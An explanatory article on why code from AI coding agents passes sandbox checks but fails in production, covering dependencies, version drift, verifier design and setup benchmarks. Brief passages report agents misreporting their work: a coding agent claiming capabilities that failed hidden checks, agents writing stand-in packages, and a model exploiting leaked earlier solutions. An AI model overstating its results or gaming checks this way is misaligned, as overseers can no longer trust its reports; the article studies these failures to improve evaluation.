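# Why code that works in an AI agent's sandbox can fail in real use

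## What is an agent sandbox, and how can it differ from the system where the code will run?

An agent sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an AI agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop) writes software and a program then tests it. It is usually a container or a virtual machine. Production is the real system where that software later runs for its users. Developers use sandboxes to train and score agents because trial and error is unsafe on live databases and financial services, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and because a fair comparison needs the same conditions for every agent. In computer security, "sandbox" means an environment that restricts what an untrusted program may touch, and AI researchers also use the word for simulators, digital twins and supervised trials, as *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo,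 2026) notes.

### An ordinary deployment

Code can pass its tests in one environment and fail in another for ordinary reasons. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading application that one developer built with an AI coding assistant, without writing any source code by hand. The first version took three working days and came with 415 automated tests. On the developer's machine, it graded a real exam with 27 students and 324 answers. Moving the application to a rented server in the EU exposed four problems that the local tests had missed.

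One fault was a corrupted login credential. The credential was a password hash, a scrambled form of a password, and it contained dollar signs. Docker Compose, which starts containers from a configuration file, removed them, and the server rejected the credential. According to Docker's *Interpolation*, Compose treats a dollar sign followed by a letter or underscore as the start of a variable name. If no such variable exists, it prints a warning and substitutes an empty string, so a hash containing `$abc` loses those characters. The developer doubled every dollar sign, which keeps a literal one, and had production read its secrets from a file. Running `docker compose config` locally could have caught the fault, since Docker's *Set, use, and manage variables in a Compose file with interpolation* explains that the command prints the settings after substitution.

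The application also needed a package that was on the developer's machine but missing from the manifest, the file that lists a project's dependencies, so the export screen failed the first time anyone opened it on the server. A local test could have caught this too, but it would have had to start from an empty machine, install only what the manifest listed, and then open the export screen.

Next, the private code repository would not clone until the developer installed a read-only key on the server. Trying the clone from a container without the developer's credentials would have shown that a key was necessary, but not whether the real server had one. An EU server was fine for a demonstration with synthetic data, but real exam data had to stay in Switzerland. No test would have revealed this requirement, because the code was correct and would have run equally well in either location.

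Weber and colleagues call each issue minor, and now that the fixes are written down, a first deployment takes about thirty minutes. But most scores for coding agents don't account for such issues. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) observes that the usual benchmarks run agents in closed sandboxes against prepackaged tests, and cover deployment configuration separately, if at all.

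### From task to score

Docker's *What is a container?* defines a container as an ordinary process that runs in isolation, with its own file system, its own view of the network and, optionally, limits on memory and processor time. Its files come from an image, a saved package of operating-system files, language runtime, libraries, code and settings. An image never changes once built. Each container adds a writable layer on top of the image, and anything the program writes there is lost when the container is deleted. Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system that manages the hardware, whereas a virtual machine boots its own.

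Terminal-Bench, a much-used benchmark of 89 tasks, shows what a task consists of. As *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) sets out, each has a written instruction, a container environment, a test suite and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach. Scoring then goes roughly like this:

1. The harness, meaning the software that runs the evaluation, builds the task's image or reuses a stored copy, and starts a container from it.
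2. The agent reads the instruction, edits files, installs packages and runs commands until it submits its work or reaches a limit on time or steps.
3. The harness collects the output.
4. The verifier, the tests or program that decide whether the output passes, runs.
5. The harness records the verdict. In an evaluation it counts towards a success rate; in training it becomes a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to earn more of it.

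*DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for document work, follows this sequence and keeps the verifier separate from the agent, which exits before checking begins. Benchmarks differ, however, in which state they give the verifier, where state means everything that persists between operations, including files, database rows, caches and running processes. In *Terminal-World* (2026), the verifier runs inside the same sandbox state that the agent left behind. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can configure deployments. Its harness instead collects only the files that the task names in advance, destroys the live environment, and rebuilds the system from those files in a fresh sandbox before any check runs.

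Suppose an agent starts a database by typing a command but never adds that command to a configuration file. A verifier that checks the state the agent left behind finds a working database. If the environment is rebuilt first, no database is running and the submission fails, as it would on a new server where nobody had typed the command. Rebuilding is clearly the better test for code that someone will install elsewhere. But if the task was to repair a particular running machine, it makes sense to check that machine directly, because its state is the result.

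State can also leak from one attempt to the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting every attempt in a clean environment, partly because its Claude model had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

### The layers

A fidelity gap is any difference between the sandbox and production that can change whether code works. It can cause a false pass, where code passes in the sandbox but fails in production, or a false failure, where code fails in the sandbox but would have worked in production.

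| Layer | Example of a difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | The sandbox image happens to contain a library that the manifest omits. A clean server lacks it. | False pass |
| Network | A program downloads a file when it starts. The sandbox blocks outside connections and production allows them. | False failure |
| Credentials and services | A simulated payment service accepts any key. The real one rejects a key without the right permission. | False pass |
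| Files and data | Every date in the test data has the same format. Customers' records contain several. | False pass |
| Load | Two users save the same record at once and one change is lost. The sandbox only ever has one user. | False pass |
| Resource limits | A job reads a whole file into memory. The sandbox has 16 gigabytes and the server has two. | False pass |
| Kernel | A tool reads the processor's performance counters. The sandbox's substitute kernel does not offer them. | False failure |

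The kernel is the least visible of these layers. Some sandboxes run gVisor, software that intercepts an application's system calls (its requests to the kernel) and handles them in place of the kernel. According to its compatibility table, gVisor fully or partly implements 274 of 350 Linux system calls. The 76 it lacks include the call that reads performance counters. Most programs are unaffected, because language runtimes and libraries generally fall back on a call that works.

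Wrong answers that raise no error are harder to notice than a crash. The simulated service in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) produced them in two ways. It ignored misspelled field names, so a query meant to filter the records returned the entire database, and the agent proceeded as if the filter had worked. It also returned records in the order they were created, which put some of them out of reach of any query. The researchers found this second fault by deliberately auditing the simulator, not through a failing test, and they discarded 51 pilot runs in total.

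These differences matter more for some uses of a score than for others. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that comparing models requires matched conditions for all candidates, which a sandbox can provide even while omitting much of what happens in deployment. That seems right for a claim about which model did better on these tasks in this environment. A claim that the code will work for its users needs more evidence, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting, with each result, how closely the test matched the deployment in its tools, data, permissions, response times and failure conditions, among other things.

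### Failures of the code and failures of the agent

Everything in the table concerns whether an agent's finished code runs somewhere else. But the agent also does its work in the sandbox, and that work can fail before the code is finished. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a task that asks for a Bayesian network, which is a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other AI models implement the mathematics with the standard library and stay well below the limit.

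If the harness records the crash as a failure, that result reflects the agent's habits and the size of its container, not whether the code would work in production, because there is no code. Sometimes the agent isn't at fault at all, as when the model provider's service goes down partway through a run. Ding and colleagues exclude such service errors and harness errors from all their success rates, and treat an agent's evaluation as invalid if these errors affect more than 10% of its runs. Evaluators may also drop whole tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, for two of its models because of infrastructure problems.

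The two kinds of failure need different fixes. The environment where the agent works must provide enough memory, time and network access, but it doesn't have to resemble production for the delivered code to be sound. Resemblance matters in the environment where the verifier runs that code. A leak of earlier solutions, as in Anthropic's internal tasks, is an unusual case because the copied code may work well in production. The pass is then correct about the code but misleading about the agent's ability to solve the task.

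### Why one number is not enough

The obvious way to measure the gap is to subtract the success rate in production from the success rate in the sandbox. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, take over this definition from robotics, where engineers have long compared simulators with real machines. Its weakness shows up as soon as one looks at individual outputs. Suppose an agent produces 100 programs and someone runs every one of them in both environments:

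| | Works in production | Fails in production |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the sandbox | 70 | 10 |
| Fails in the sandbox | 5 | 15 |

The sandbox success rate is 70 + 10, or 80%. The production rate is 70 + 5, or 75%. The gap is five percentage points, which sounds tolerable, yet the sandbox gave the wrong verdict on 15 programs. False failures cancel false passes in the subtraction:

gap = (false passes − false failures) / all outputs

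wrong verdicts = (false passes + false failures) / all outputs

So the absolute gap between the two rates is only a lower bound on the share of wrong verdicts. Suppose that 80 of 100 programs work in the sandbox and 75 work in production. There could be as few as five wrong verdicts, if 75 programs work in both places, five only in the sandbox and 20 in neither. There could also be 45, if 55 work in both, 25 only in the sandbox and 20 only in production. Even when the gap is zero, verdicts can be wrong if equal numbers of programs work only in the sandbox and only in production.

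The table also shows how far to trust a single verdict, which the two rates do not. Ten of the 80 passes are false, so a team that releases code because it passed would be wrong one time in eight. Five of the 20 failures are false, or one in four. A training run that used these verdicts would reward ten programs that do not work and withhold the reward from five that do. Filling in the table requires a paired run, in which the same outputs go through both environments. Two averages from separate sets of outputs would not be enough, even if neither had any sampling error.

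### Unrealistic environments and weak tests

Some tests pass on broken code because they don't check the case that fails, not because the sandbox is unrealistic. In the most severe defect that Weber and colleagues report, edits to one exam appeared in another because the program reused question identifiers across exams. Several hundred passing tests and an automated check of the interface missed the bug, and a person at the screen found it. The existing tests would have missed it even on the production server. A test that created two exams with the same question identifiers and edited one of them would have caught it on the developer's laptop.

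Their document preview failed because it relied on a type of embedded link that real browsers block for security reasons. The automated tests did not use a real browser, so nothing blocked the link, and more tests in the same environment would not have caught the problem. Catching the missing package would have required both a clean installation and a test that opened the export screen.

Flawed tests are common even in prominent benchmarks, and making the sandbox identical to production would not fix them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In some, the tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. In others, the tests check for details that the instructions never mention, so working code fails. Rigid grading can also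 reject good answers. On another benchmark, Anthropic found a grader that penalised the answer 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991.

A weak test and a difference between environments produce results in the same cells of the four-way table, so the counts alone do not show which one to fix. Running the same verifier in production, or in a close copy of it, distinguishes the two. If a program that passed in the sandbox now fails, the difference in environment caused the failure. If it passes again but users still run into the bug, the test is too weak.

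## Why does code that runs in its author's container fail on a clean machine?

Weber and colleagues' manifest was missing a package, which went unnoticed at first because the developer's own machine already had it. The same can happen in a container. Agents can easily leave software out of a manifest because they install it by running commands as they work, then hand over only files.

### What the container supplies

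Suppose an agent's program fails because the Python module `lxml` is missing. The agent installs it with `pip install lxml`, and the program now works in that container. But unless the agent also adds `lxml` to `requirements.txt`, the file that usually lists a Python project's dependencies, the program will fail in any container that doesn't already have `lxml`.

System libraries are harder to spot, because a language's manifest usually has no place for them. The Python package pyzbar, which reads barcodes, needs libzbar0, which comes from the operating system's package manager and not from pip, as Vangala and Malik (2026) point out in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*. On a clean machine, pip will install everything in a complete `requirements.txt`, and the program will still fail when it tries to load libzbar0.

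Leftovers from earlier builds can have the same effect. If an agent deletes a Java source file that another file still uses, the compiled copy may stay in the build folder and keep the program working. A fresh copy of the project has no build folder, so it won't compile. Fixed paths can also cause failures, since a program that opens `/workspace/config.json` works only where that folder exists.

Code written by people has the same problem. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Docker-Eval*, collected 334 issues from 40 GitHub repositories in nine programming languages, and tried to set up each project in a stock image with the standard installation commands for its language. This produced an environment ready for testing in only 67 cases, or 20%. Incomplete manifests are part of the reason, but a project may also need a newer compiler than the stock image has.

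Fu and colleagues then had agents write a Dockerfile (the recipe from which Docker builds an image) and a test script for each issue. The best of ten models succeeded 37.7% of the time. The most common failure was that the image would not build, which happened in 36% of attempts, averaged over the models. These were 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better, but the differences between languages may last longer. The success rate averaged 54.5% on Go projects, which the researchers attributed to Go's reproducible module system and light use of system libraries. No model got above 15% on Java projects.

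*HerAgent* (2026), which presents a tool for saving checkpoints while an agent sets up a project, attributes 45.6% of such failures to incomplete dependencies, 17.5% to conflicts between dependencies and 6.3% to missing system tools. Even the data-analysis library pandas failed to build, because the build tool mesonpy was missing.

### 300 projects on clean machines

Those figures concern existing projects, most of which presumably worked for somebody. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) measured how often projects newly written by agents run for anyone else. They gave the same 100 prompts to the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini (Google). In each prompt, they asked for complete code and a manifest of all dependencies and their versions, and stressed that the result had to work in a clean environment. The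 researchers then installed each manifest's dependencies on an Ubuntu server, ran the project, and reset the server before the next one. They counted a project as a failure if it needed an extra package or any edit.

Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran unaided. The rate was 89.2% in Python (107 of 120), 61.9% in JavaScript (65 of 105) and 44.0% in Java (33 of 75).

Although the paper's subtitle refers to "dependency gaps", undeclared dependencies caused only ten of the 95 failures, so about 3% of all the projects failed for this reason. Fifty failures came from errors in the code, such as uninitialised variables. Most of those errors would have stopped the program in its author's container too. Another 16 projects were too malformed to process, four had system-level conflicts, and the remaining 15 had assorted problems, including packages that required incompatible versions of a third package.

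The line between code errors and environment problems is blurry, however. The researchers classed wrong assumptions about file locations and malformed configuration for Maven (Java's build tool) as code errors, but both could reasonably count as environment problems. Their server also started with 91 packages, 20 of them beyond the Ubuntu defaults, so a project that forgot to declare one of those would have run anyway. The paper says in one place that 13% of projects had incomplete manifests and in another that 13 projects, or 4.3%, did. Its counts for each agent add up to 13 projects, which matches the second figure.

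The 31.7% failure rate also does not measure false passes, because the researchers did not first check which projects worked in the agent's own environment.

### First attempts and repairs

The follow-up by Vangala and Malik is larger and uses a stricter definition of a clean machine. Its 50 tasks include a CSV analyser, a file encryptor and a spell checker, and none needs an outside service or a password. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist each wrote a solution to every task in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, producing 600 projects. Claude Code then repeated its 200 projects twice, bringing the total to 1,000 runs.

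The researchers started every project in a new container built from a bare Ubuntu 22.04 image. They had added little more than the compiler or interpreter, build tools and a tracing program, and had deliberately left out common development libraries such as OpenSSL, libcurl and SQLite. When a project failed, a researcher copied the error message into the conversation and the agent revised its code and manifest, up to ten times.

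The table sets the results beside those of the 2025 study, which did not include C++.

| Agent and language | Vangala and colleagues, unaided | Vangala and Malik, first attempt | Vangala and Malik, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Python | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Code, JavaScript | 60% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Code, Java | 80% | 18% | 100% |
| Claude Code, C++ | – | 36% | 100% |
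| Codex, Python | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Codex, JavaScript | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Codex, Java | 24% | between 44% and 88% | 100% |
| Codex, C++ | – | 44% | 94% |
| Gemini, Python | 100% | 32% | 100% |
| Gemini, JavaScript | 71% | 84% | 100% |
| Gemini, Java | 28% | about 50% | 96% |
| Gemini, C++ | – | 80% | 98% |

Claude Code in Java improved the most, from 18% on the first attempt to 100% after repairs. Most repairs took one to three rounds. All three agents would look nearly perfect on a benchmark that recorded only the final result.

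The C++ failures show most clearly how a container with many libraries installed can hide dependency problems. Claude Code failed on its first attempt at 32 of the 50 C++ tasks, and in 28 of them the final error was a system library missing from the container. Many of those 28 would presumably have built on a developer's workstation with the libraries installed. The same error stopped five of Codex's 28 failed projects and none of Gemini's ten. The agents repaired all of these failures once they had seen the error message. Agents seem mostly to need a clean machine to test their code on, and Vangala and Malik similarly recommend feedback from the real deployment target.

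One successful trial doesn't show that the next version of the program will work, though. Claude Code never declared the same packages in all three of its runs for any task in any language. It also added outside packages to about 92% of the tasks that the researchers had judged solvable with the language's standard library alone. A team that regenerates a program instead of editing it has to repeat the clean installation.

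### Why the two studies disagree

Claude Code's first-attempt rate in Java was 80% in one study and 18% in the other. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 32% in Python but rose in Java. These gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, even though the 2025 study had only 25 Java projects per agent.

Several things changed at once. The 2025 prompts included web servers, machine-learning pipelines and applications with database connectors, while the later tasks were all self-contained. The agents were also newer. The change in the prompt's wording may matter a good deal too. Both prompts required all dependencies and their versions, but the later one also required an exact version for every transitive dependency. Vangala and Malik regard this as the agents' best case because the prompt specifies everything. But the agent must also produce a long list of version numbers that all exist and work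 together, and one mistake can stop the installation.

Some evidence suggests that models find it hard to choose package versions that install. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from the programming forum Stack Overflow. They ran the tasks once asking for a `requirements.txt`, in which the models often left versions out, and once asking for a version number beside each import. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave versions for 8% of libraries in the first format and 91% in the second, and the number of tasks whose packages failed to install rose from 118 to 343. GPT-5.4 went from giving versions for 6% of libraries to 95%, but its installation failures stayed about level (129 and 124). Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures rose slightly, from 221 to 241.

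This explanation fits the Python rows of the table fairly well, because Gemini's rate collapsed while those of Codex and Claude Code held steady. It is still only a guess, because the models and formats differ between the studies and the Python data don't explain Claude Code's fall in Java. Vangala and Malik also found that projects with longer manifests were less likely to run first time in Python, Java and C++, but that may be because harder tasks need more packages. They classify first-attempt failures by cause only for C++, so their results can't settle the question for Java. Running the same tasks with and without the demand for exact versions would settle it.

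Vangala and colleagues advised organisations to choose an agent based on their programming language, partly because of Claude Code's results in Java. Given the later numbers, that advice looks unsafe to follow.

### Declared, installed and traced

A project can run on a clean machine even if its manifest names only a few of the packages it uses. To describe this, Vangala and Malik compare three lists for each project. The declared list contains the packages in the agent's first manifest. The installed list contains every package that the package manager reports after installing the final manifest. The traced list contains the packages whose files the program opened during one run, as recorded by a tool that intercepts the program's requests to the operating system.

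Their example is a Python project that declares only pandas. To install pandas, pip must also install five packages that it relies on, directly or indirectly: numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six. One declared package has become six installed ones, an expansion of six to one. Now suppose that a run of the program opens files from all of these except tzdata. The three mismatches that the researchers define then come out as follows:

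| Mismatch | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom | Declared but not traced, as a share of declared packages | 0 of 1, or 0% |
| Hidden | Traced but not declared, as a share of traced packages | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Bloat | Installed but not traced, as a share of installed packages | 1 of 6, or 17% |

Nothing is wrong with this project, despite its hidden rate of 80%. Pandas lists its own requirements, and pip reads that list and fetches the other packages on any machine with access to the package index. The most common hidden packages in the study's Python projects are `six`, `python-dateutil` and `pytz`, all of which appear in this example.

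A hidden package causes trouble in two situations. The first is when the program's own code imports it directly. A machine-learning project in the 2025 study imported numpy without declaring it, which works only as long as some declared package needs numpy. The second is when the package is on the traced list but not the installed list, because it must then have come from the image, and a machine without that image won't have it.

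The measured rates vary widely by language. About 5% of declared packages were phantom in Python and Java, compared with 49% in JavaScript. In JavaScript, 62% of the packages in use were hidden, and 22% of installed packages were unused.

Deleting every phantom dependency would be a mistake, because tracing one run can miss packages the program needs. In C++, some libraries consist only of source text that the compiler copies into the program, so there is no separate file to open later. The most common phantom in the study, nlohmann_json, is one of these libraries, and a program that uses it won't compile without it. Tracing also covers only the features used during the run. If the manifest for Weber and colleagues' application had listed the export package, tracing a run that never opened the export screen would still have marked the package as phantom, and removing it from the manifest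 would have recreated the original bug.

### Is a 13.5-fold expansion a problem?

The best-known finding from the 2025 study is that projects need on average 13.5 times as many packages at runtime as they declare. Vangala and colleagues call this a "gap between specified and actual requirements" and say that it makes reproduction nearly impossible without extensive debugging. The 13.5 figure is doubtful. It matches the average of three ratios in the paper (12.3 for Python, 9.7 for JavaScript and 18.4 for Java), but a chart in the same paper gives 2.5, 1.0 and 9.5, which average 4.3. Also, for JavaScript and Java, the researchers took the "runtime" count from the package manager's dependency tree, which lists the packages that are installed, not the ones the program loads.

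Even if the number were reliable, it would not measure failure, because package managers install transitive dependencies automatically. Vangala and Malik found the largest expansion in JavaScript, where projects ended up with 11.4 times as many packages as they declared, yet all three agents did well there on the first attempt (84% to 96%). C++ had almost no expansion, because its build tool, CMake, does not fetch transitive packages the way pip does. In C++, a library that the author forgot is missing, and Claude Code and Codex mostly failed there on the first attempt.

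Every additional package a project installs may contain a security flaw, clash with another package or change in a later release. One JavaScript project in the study declared three packages and installed more than 140, so it can break even if nobody changes its own code.

### Pinned versions and drift

If a manifest lists `pandas` without a version, pip normally installs the newest compatible release available when someone runs the command. If it lists `pandas==1.3.5`, the version is pinned, and pip installs only that release. Without pins, two people who install the same project a year apart may get different software. Pinning only the direct dependencies leaves the transitive ones free to change, so many package managers can write a lock file that records the exact version of every package.

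*TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) measured how often drift breaks Python projects. The researchers ran the tests of each project, taken from GitHub, twice. For the first run, they used a filter to hide everything in Python's package index released after the project's own date, so pip chose the packages it would have chosen then. For the second run, they moved the cut-off to 31 July 2025. Among projects whose tests passed with the old packages, 36.8% had at least one failure with the new ones. This figure somewhat overstates the effect of outdated project code, because it includes timeouts and faults inside the libraries, which the researchers filtered out later. The Python version could also change between the two runs.

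One of their examples is a validator for genetics data. It dates from April 2023, when its tests passed with pandas 1.3.5. By July 2025, the filter allowed pandas 2.3.1. Pandas had by then removed the `append` function, which the code used to add a row to a table, and two options it used for handling bad lines in a file. The repair was short, as repairs usually are. In the 100 projects that a researcher checked by hand, the median fix changed two lines.

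Such breaks tend to come with major releases. *DepRepair* (2026) collects cases in which developers had to edit their own source code to keep up with a new version, such as NumPy's move from 1.26 to 2.0, Pydantic's from 1.10 to 2.0 and that of the Java test framework JUnit from 4 to 5. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 27 code repositories for AI safety benchmarks and found that 21 use OpenAI's Python library, which replaced its old way of calling a model in version 1.0.0. Four of these 21 still use the old calls without stating a version, so they break on a fresh installation. Two more mix old and new calls, and no single version of the library can run both.

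A saved Docker image protects against drift much better than its Dockerfile does, because each build from the Dockerfile may download whatever versions are current. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) reviews literature reporting that the base image can also change, or disappear from the public registry after a long period without downloads. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried to build images from a sample of 2,000 GitHub repositories with Dockerfiles, and only 56% of the repositories produced an image. Drift may not explain all the failures, because some of those Dockerfiles may never have worked outside their authors' machines.

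Pinning versions helps only if the versions are right. When Wang and colleagues asked models to give a version beside each import, 11% of the version numbers did not match any published release. Several models gave version 4.8.0 of opencv-python, although that package's real version numbers have four parts, such as 4.8.0.74. The versions that did exist tended to be old, with the median predating the model's knowledge cut-off by 9 to 31 months, depending on the model. Some older packages won't install on Python 3.12 because they need the distutils module, which that release removed. Letting the package manager write the lock file from an installation that has worked is safer than having a model recall version numbers.

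A pinned sandbox tests the right package versions if production installs from the same lock file. Drift then becomes a problem only when someone upgrades. But many benchmarks keep images whose packages date from when the task was built. In an image with pandas 1.3.5, code that calls `DataFrame.append` passes, but it fails for any user who installs pandas today. Code that an agent writes for the current pandas may also fail in the old image, which is a false failure. The score from that image doesn't show whether code works with newer versions, however many tests the task has.

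The direct remedy is to run the tests under both sets of versions. *BreakGuard* (2026) does this for Java libraries. A language model writes tests for each point where a program calls the library, and the system runs them against the old and new releases. With the dated package index that Fujii and colleagues used, a benchmark could do the same for a whole Python environment by changing one date. Neither method can test against releases that don't exist yet, so a project that keeps updating its dependencies needs to repeat the check.

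### Grading in a fresh container

Grading an agent's files in a new container, as Ding and colleagues do, addresses the problem of packages that the agent installed by hand. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 480 tasks in 12 languages, in which an agent builds a whole project from a vague description. It starts a new container from the same image, copies in the agent's files and runs a test script that the agent had to write.

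The instructions warn the agent that nothing it installs interactively will survive. It must record libraries in the language's manifest, make the test script reinstall any system package it added, and avoid absolute paths. Before finishing, it should delete build folders and caches and run the tests again from scratch. These rules cover every kind of leftover described above if it came from the agent's own session. The installation commands may still fail at grading time, because the benchmark does not guarantee a network connection then.

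A fresh container from the same image still contains everything that was in the image. This limits ICAE-Bench, because Peng and colleagues prepare each task's image by installing the original project's dependencies and then removing its code. If the original project used `lxml`, the image contains `lxml`. An agent can import it without listing it in the manifest, and its program will pass in the fresh container but fail on a machine that has only Python.

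The well-stocked image lowered scores in the one comparison that Peng and colleagues report. The model GLM-5.1 passed 37.4% of test cases on 50 smaller tasks when it worked in a plain language image, and 28.4% in the well-stocked one, where it wrote nearly 14 times as much code relative to the original projects. The researchers suggest that having more components available led the model to overcomplicate its designs. The comparison covered only one model, with a capped reasoning budget, and it doesn't show how many of the passes in the well-stocked image depended on packages that the manifest omitted. To find out, one could install the programs that passed there from their manifests in the plain image and count how many still work.

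Vangala and Malik's bare Ubuntu containers are the strictest version of this check, and they can be too strict. If every production server has OpenSSL installed, a program that relies on it will work, so rejecting it would be a mistake. The best base image for grading is therefore the one production uses. If that image is unknown, as with code for the general public, it is safer to use a bare image along with a Dockerfile or installation script that names the system packages.

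Testing in a fresh container misses two problems, even with the right base image. A container built today installs today's package versions, so the test cannot reveal failures that later versions might cause. It also won't expose a stand-in that an agent wrote for a package it could not obtain, because the stand-in is among the submitted files and is copied into the new container with them. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) investigates the practice of writing such stand-ins.

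## Do passing checks show that an environment works?

Even in a clean container, the package missing from Weber and colleagues' manifest would have caused an error only when someone opened the export screen. Researchers who build agents that set up software projects therefore have to decide how much must run before an environment counts as working. Some require only that the image builds, while others require the program to perform its intended function, and the choice can change a success rate by 50 percentage points.

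### Eight checks

Suppose a Python program reads barcodes from photos and saves them in a database. It uses the package pyzbar, which needs the system library libzbar0. The table lists eight common checks, roughly from weakest to strongest, and gives a fault in this program that each could miss.

| Check | What a pass shows | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The image builds | The commands in the Dockerfile ran without error | The Dockerfile never installs the program's packages |
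| The install command exits without error | The package manager installed what the manifest lists | The manifest omits pyzbar |
| Static analysis finds no missing import | Every package that the code imports has files on disk | libzbar0 is absent, so pyzbar cannot load |
| Tests can be collected | The test files load, along with whatever they import | The database is not running |
| Packages import | The main packages load | A decoder for one photo format, which loads only on use, is missing |
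| Tests pass | The code gives the expected results in the cases tested | The tests use a stand-in for the database, and the real one lacks a table |
| Documented commands run | The program starts in the way its README describes | The program fails on the first photo |
| The intended job produces its output | A photo goes in and the right barcode appears in the database | A much larger photo exhausts the memory |

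Static analysis reads code without running it. During collection, pytest, a widely used Python test runner, imports test files to find the tests in them and stops before running any.

Real projects have these faults too. In one that *HerAgent* examines, the audio package sounddevice was installed but could not be imported because the system library PortAudio was missing. Test collection can also succeed in an incomplete environment. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) notes that pytest can collect tests that need a live Postgres database even when none is running. It may also skip a test file whose optional package is missing, so collection succeeds with fewer tests.

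The order is only approximate, because an environment can fail a weak check and pass a strong one. In another *HerAgent* case, pytest tried to collect an unfilled template as a test file and stopped with a syntax error, but the program might still have run. A program can also work on a machine that has no test runner.

An earlier *HerAgent* paper, from February 2026, groups the checks into three levels: the dependencies install, the tests run, and the main program or its integration tests run. An environment reaches a level as soon as one command at that level succeeds, and printing a version number is enough for the middle level. This helps guide an agent through setup, but a project with five main commands could reach the top level with four of them broken.

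### What setup benchmarks count as success

*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) uses light checks so that it can cover many projects. It has 329 Python repositories and 665 in Java or Kotlin, and the agent has to write a shell script that sets up each one. A Python setup succeeds if the script exits without error and the static analyser pyright then finds no missing imports. Java and Kotlin projects have to compile. The paper acknowledges that these checks miss problems that appear only when the program runs. *EnvPilot* (2026) criticises *EnvBench* for this, and its own benchmark of 112 tasks requires at least one of the project's test suites to run.

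In 2025 the best agent on EnvBench, which used GPT-4o, set up 6.69% of the Python repositories. Scores on setup benchmarks have risen a great deal since. The November 2026 *HerAgent* paper reports results with GPT-5.4 on four others, making three attempts at each project:

| Benchmark | What counts as success | At least one success in three attempts | Success rate in each round of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
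| Repo2Run | The image builds and pytest can run or collect the tests | 94.0% | 75–86% |
| Installamatic | At least one test passes | 92.5% | 75–90% |
| SetupBench (54 projects) | A command chosen for the project succeeds | 90.7% | 69–76% |
| ExecutionAgent | The project builds and its tests pass, fail and skip in the expected numbers | 80.0% | 64–70% |

The benchmark that compares whole test results has the lowest scores, but that may be because its projects span 14 programming languages, while Repo2Run and Installamatic use only Python. Measuring how much the check itself affects the scores requires applying several checks to the same environments.

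*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 44 repositories of AI research code. Four agents each started from a container with graphics drivers but no machine-learning packages. When an agent finished, the researchers froze its environment and ran hidden checks. In 80% to 93% of the environments, depending on the agent, the machine-learning framework could detect the graphics processor (GPU). But the repository's own training or inference program ran on a GPU in only 42% to 49%, and across several GPUs in 34% to 38%. Each rate excludes repositories that don't support that kind of run.

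The Sapiens repository shows how this happens. It uses mmcv, a computer-vision library written partly in Python and partly in code that must be compiled for the exact version of the framework. `import mmcv` can succeed without the compiled parts. Two agents produced environments of more than 11 gigabytes in which the GPU was visible, but in both, training stopped as soon as it reached a compiled operation.

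Codex left the smallest share of imports unresolved (23.6%) but had the lowest rate of visible GPUs, so fewer missing imports did not mean a better environment. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 claimed 20 capabilities that failed the hidden checks, and Codex claimed four such capabilities. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to Codex leaving uncertain fields blank.

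### A prosecutor and a judge

*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for general Python projects. Eight systems had up to an hour to set up each of 100 EnvBench repositories in a fresh Ubuntu container. All eight used the same language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, and two were versions of the paper's own agent, SetupX.

Three of the systems were specialised setup tools with success signals of their own, such as an image that built or an install command that exited without error. The researchers compared these signals with the verdict of two further AI agents, a prosecutor and a judge. The procedure goes as follows:

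1. The prosecutor identifies the project's language and build system, and reads the record of the setup.
2. It imports the main dependencies, using the same Python interpreter that the setup agent configured.
3. It tries a sample of the commands that the README documents.
4. It runs the test suite and compares the results with those from the setup.
5. It lists charges, each with evidence. Its instructions are to prosecute when in doubt.
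6. The judge runs one or two commands to test each charge. It dismisses a charge if the evidence is wrong, if only an optional dependency is missing, or if something outside the setup caused the failure.
7. If the judge upholds any charge, the setup fails.

In the barcode example, the prosecutor might charge that pyzbar does not load. The judge would try the import, see the error about libzbar0 and uphold the charge. If the prosecutor also complained that one test needs a website that is down, the judge would dismiss that charge as an external problem.

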